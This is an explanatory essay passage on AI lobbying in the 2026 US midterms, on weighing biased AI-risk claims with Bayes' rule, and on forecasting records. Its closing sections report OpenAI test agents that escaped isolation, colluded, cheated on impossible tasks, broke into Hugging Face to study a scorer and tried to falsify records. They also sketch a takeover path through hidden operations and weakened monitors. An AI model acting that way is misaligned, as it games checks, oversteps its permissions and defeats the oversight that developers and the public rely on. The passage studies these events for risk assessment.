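AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Two networks of *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, took opposite sides in the midterms of 3 November. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total.

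| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers include | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent on the Alex Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

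Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which inflates its success rate. The two networks spent most heavily on the race of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million spent for and against him in federal records, out of $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

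The AI industry's best-known political committee spent $8 million to defeat a politician who took warnings about AI seriously, which it would hardly have done if those warnings helped the industry. Brockman and Andreessen evidently thought such politicians would cost them money. This is good evidence that developers have an interest in playing down the danger, although their committee says it wants one national set of rules instead of fifty different ones. Brockman was also spending his own money, while his company's chief executive was warning about extinction. By September, the company was asking for national regulation.

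His employees seem to have noticed the conflict. He had given $25 million earlier in the year, but after the Bores race many employees objected so strongly that he withdrew a second donation of the same amount. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said in October that he would not give again.

Public First is harder to classify. Amodei gave it $1 million, a small sum for the head of such a valuable company. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic could profit from stricter rules if it already takes most of the precautions they require and its competitors don't. This would differ from the capture Andreessen describes, because the rules would raise costs mainly for companies about as big as Anthropic. Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, so its support fits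 sincere concern and commercial advantage about equally well.

Both networks grew wary of the general election. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races, which he attributes to public anger about data centres and jobs. One large exception came at the end, when a committee closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

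Political spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

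Democrats won the House, and several have promised to regulate or investigate AI companies. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out to reporters that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. While those votes are missing, a company can call for strict national rules with little risk of having to follow them, so its position on a state bill that might pass is better evidence of what it wants.

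## How much weight each group's judgement deserves

Most of what people hear about AI risk comes from someone who has an interest in the answer or doesn't know much about the subject. Listeners can still learn from such a person, but how much they should learn depends on how likely that person would be to say the same thing if it were false.

### Discounting an interested speaker

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is either high or low, and a listener thinks the two equally likely. An executive who profits from AI tells her it is low. If the risk really is low, he would say so with probability 0.95. If it is high, he would still say so with probability 0.70, because he has talked himself into it or wants to protect his shares. After he has spoken, the chance that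 the risk is high is

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

His reassurance lowers her estimate of the chance of high risk only from 50 percent to about 42, since he would probably have given it either way. If he instead says the risk is high, her estimate rises from 50 percent to about 86, because he would say so with probability 0.30 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. For the same reason, a warning from someone who gives up shares to make it is stronger evidence than a reassurance from someone who keeps them.

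The 86 percent figure assumes that giving a warning harms the speaker. Suppose instead that alarm brings him donors, publicity or a law that hurts his rivals, so that he would warn of high risk with probability 0.90 if the risk were high and 0.60 if it were not. His warning then raises the listener's estimate only to 60 percent. But if he tells her that the risk is low, she should take him seriously.

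| Speaker | Chance of high risk after he says "low" (%) | Chance of high risk after he says "high" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profits from calm | 42 | 86 |
| Profits from alarm | 20 | 60 |
| Knows nothing about AI | 50 | 50 |

Company heads are hard to place in this table. OpenAI's opposition to California's safety bill suggests that it benefits from public calm, while Anthropic might benefit from stricter rules. A listener who can't decide which incentive applies to Dario Amodei should end up between 60 and 86 percent after hearing his warning. Fear that came entirely from films would belong in the bottom row.

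It also matters whether speakers formed their opinions independently. If ten executives who profit from public calm had each studied the evidence alone, and their biases were unrelated, their reassurances should lower the listener's estimate from 50 percent to below 5. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, she should stay at 42 percent. The same applies to ten safety researchers who all learned the case for danger from the same few books.

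### A charge that fits both sides

People who dislike a conclusion about AI often accuse the other side of bias and leave the argument there. They say that a developer plays down the danger because he sells AI, or that a campaigner plays it up because her donors fear it. Both accusations may be true, but even together they help very little in judging how dangerous AI is. In the invented example, a listener hears "low" from a man who profits from reassuring people and "high" from one who profits from alarming them, and her estimate ends up at about 52 percent, almost where it started.

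The accusation is also too easy to make. Anyone could say that the people who study nuclear war or climate change need the danger to be real, and that the people who cause it need it to be small. Because this argument works equally well for every danger, we can't use it to judge how large the danger from AI is.

Selection may raise the estimates of AI safety researchers, but it may also lower those of professional forecasters. A forecaster who came to think the risk was large might leave general forecasting to work on it, and those who remained would be less worried on average.

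Some of the people least worried about AI have no obvious stake in it, so AI companies' profits don't explain their scepticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. They may have a different bias, because they earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two, where predicting no dramatic change is usually right.

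An accusation of bias is more useful when it predicts errors we can check. For example, if developers are wishful thinkers, we would expect them to repeatedly underestimate how often their safeguards will fail. We can test this by comparing their past forecasts with what happened, and a group's forecasting record counts for or against it whatever its motives were.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

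The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped found the institute, showed that many experts make predictions too vague to check. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait.

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

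| What AI achieved | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Over all the questions with known answers, experts working within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. On green technology, however, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field,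 which helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts.

A sample of educated members of the public scored about as well as the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is a good reason to give little weight to the public's opinion of what AI will be able to do by a given year.

The experts' record isn't impressive either. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it still didn't beat the rule that trends would continue. The median of many informed people therefore deserves more weight than a number from one famous person, such as Jensen Huang's zero or Evan Hubinger's 10 percent.

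### The same questions for experts and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the monthly survey that the institute now runs with a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the public members had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so they may be better informed than average, although the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

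The table combines results from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which followed in May and June.

| Median forecast or share of group (2026) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
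| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general but gives a specific disaster only about half the probability that experts do. In Pew's 2024 survey, the public expected major harm more often than experts did. Pew asked about harm in words and didn't define it, so people's answers may have reflected how they felt about AI, whereas the institute asked for the probability of an event with a fixed size and deadline. The public also expects slower progress, which would give AI fewer chances to cause a large accident by 2050. If the experts are right about such accidents, the public is worrying too little about them.

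Superforecasters have changed their views of AI more than experts or the public have. In 2022 they underestimated AI more than the experts did, but they now expect faster improvement than the experts do. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points in nine months, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

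Superforecasters remain less worried than experts about the worst outcomes. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters' medians as 0.88 and 2.4 percent. So the superforecasters' low estimates don't come from expecting AI to stay weak. In the written answers, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one could happen.

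Like Politico's poll question, the institute's also covers disasters other than a takeover and misses a takeover that leaves people alive.

All three groups may still be underestimating AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December.

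Faster progress should make forecasters more worried, and we can estimate roughly how much. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Suppose these were the only two possibilities, and an expert gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Her overall estimate would be 1.8 percent (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). If she then raised the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, her estimate would be 3.4 percent. Even a large mistake about speed would not bring her close to Hubinger's figure. To get there, she would have to change her mind about what happens once AI is very capable, which nobody has a track record of predicting.

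### Forecasts that nobody can score

Chivers reported Paul Christiano's warning about losing control, which placed the danger "in the very near term". That phrase gives no number or date, so nobody could ever show the warning to be wrong. More precision wouldn't help much because, as Harford notes, setting a deadline and waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die.

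Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and another gives 10 percent. Anyone could compare their forecasts afterwards only if people survive, and survival would favour the first forecaster only slightly, because he gave it a 99.9 percent chance and the other gave it 90 percent. Someone who had trusted them equally should then put the chance that the first had the better estimate at about 53 percent.

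Accuracy on smaller questions offers little help in deciding whose judgement of long-term risk deserves more weight. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks. Predicting a test score requires a sense of how fast AI improves, but predicting extinction also requires judging whether people could control a system unlike any they have built, so someone might be good at the first and bad at the second. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but most of those will also concern events short of extinction.

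Harford sees more promise in forecasting disasters of many sizes, since we can observe the small ones and may learn something from them about the large ones. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a project that uses AI models to make such forecasts. On 10 September, the four models' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030 and 6 percent by 2050. For 2050, the lowest estimate was 1.5 percent, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

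One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test in July 2026, but that test can include only questions that people have been able to score. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, so anyone who discounts what those companies say about risk has some reason to discount their models' forecasts too. The models also learned from what people have written about AI, so they are not an independent check on human opinion.

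In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can count past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has a tested method for estimating this probability. If someone announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they point out, we would ask for the evidence and ignore the percentage. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't provide any. Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of extinction, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan himself advises the institute's panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

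This is a strong argument against quoting 2 percent as if someone had measured it, but a weaker reason to ignore the forecasts, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. Even the superforecasters' 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify many cheap precautions. The case for a very expensive one, such as halting AI development for decades, could depend heavily on whether the true figure is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and no group's forecasts are good enough to settle that.

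### The attack on Hugging Face

The panel made its forecasts of catastrophe about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

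OpenAI was testing its agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, although they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

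Hundreds of agents apparently broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got their answers. They don't seem to have been after the answers themselves, which they had already worked out how to produce. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

People who expect machines to rebel out of hatred or ambition would find little support in this. The agents were pursuing a passing score and treated the limits on their behaviour as obstacles, much like Stuart Russell's coffee robot. People who doubted that companies could keep AI under control have better grounds to feel vindicated, but their credit is limited because a general worry that AI will get out of hand fits almost any accident, and members of the public on the institute's panel thought serious accidents less likely than the experts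 did.

The attack does more damage to developers' assurances. OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, and insider.gr reports that the researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in while it was happening. Even an honest and unbiased engineer would have said, wrongly, that the agents were contained. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Developers know far more than outsiders about how they build their systems, but in this case that knowledge wasn't enough for them to see what the systems were doing.

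METR's report also comes from people with interests, which they disclose with unusual frankness. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. These pressures would mostly have made the report more favourable to OpenAI, so its embarrassing findings are more credible than its compliments. The investigators also had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

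How much the attack should change someone's estimate of takeover risk depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose she had put the chance that the risk was high at 5 percent, and thought an incident like this was twice as likely if the risk was high as if it was low. She should now put that chance at about 10 percent. She should hardly change her estimate if she thought such accidents were bound to happen whether the risk was high or low, but she has more to reconsider if she had been sure that developers could contain their agents.

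### From a failed test to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that is more alarmed in tone than the report. She lists five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents involved and their reason for attacking. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try to falsify the records of their actions. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

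It is hard to say what this measures, but it is not a probability. Cotra extrapolates from how much larger, more cooperative and more deceptive the misbehaviour had become. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expects the most advanced agents to be capable of that within about six months. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of how it builds AI. If governments and armies depended on the company's AI by then, the agents could seize power.

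Each step requires something that did not happen in July. The agents would have to pursue a goal that outlasted their tasks, hide from people who were looking for them, and influence the training of later models. Some readers of the essay doubted that most routes to a takeover would be open within six months, though one pointed out that Cotra's deadline applies only to the first step. Another reader questioned the idea of "rogue agency", since the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks. That is probably a fair description of what happened in July, but it is only partly reassuring, because an agent that deceives people to finish a task can do as much harm as one that seeks power, if the task is large enough.

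The July attack also ended. Activity on the agents' main message board fell sharply by 13 July, after many of their runs had stopped, and OpenAI later contained the agents. METR doesn't know why so many runs stopped at about the same time. People lost control only temporarily, during a test, which falls well short of a takeover.

Cotra fears that future agents could hide better, so there may be no warning as clear as this one before it is too late. She may be right, but people who share her fear can't consistently treat both an attack and its absence as signs of danger. If a visible attack raises their estimate of the risk of a takeover, a year without one should lower it, at least slightly. How far it should fall depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack.

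Outsiders can't judge that from a company's word alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to find out, after an accident, which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned fix would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff spent at OpenAI.
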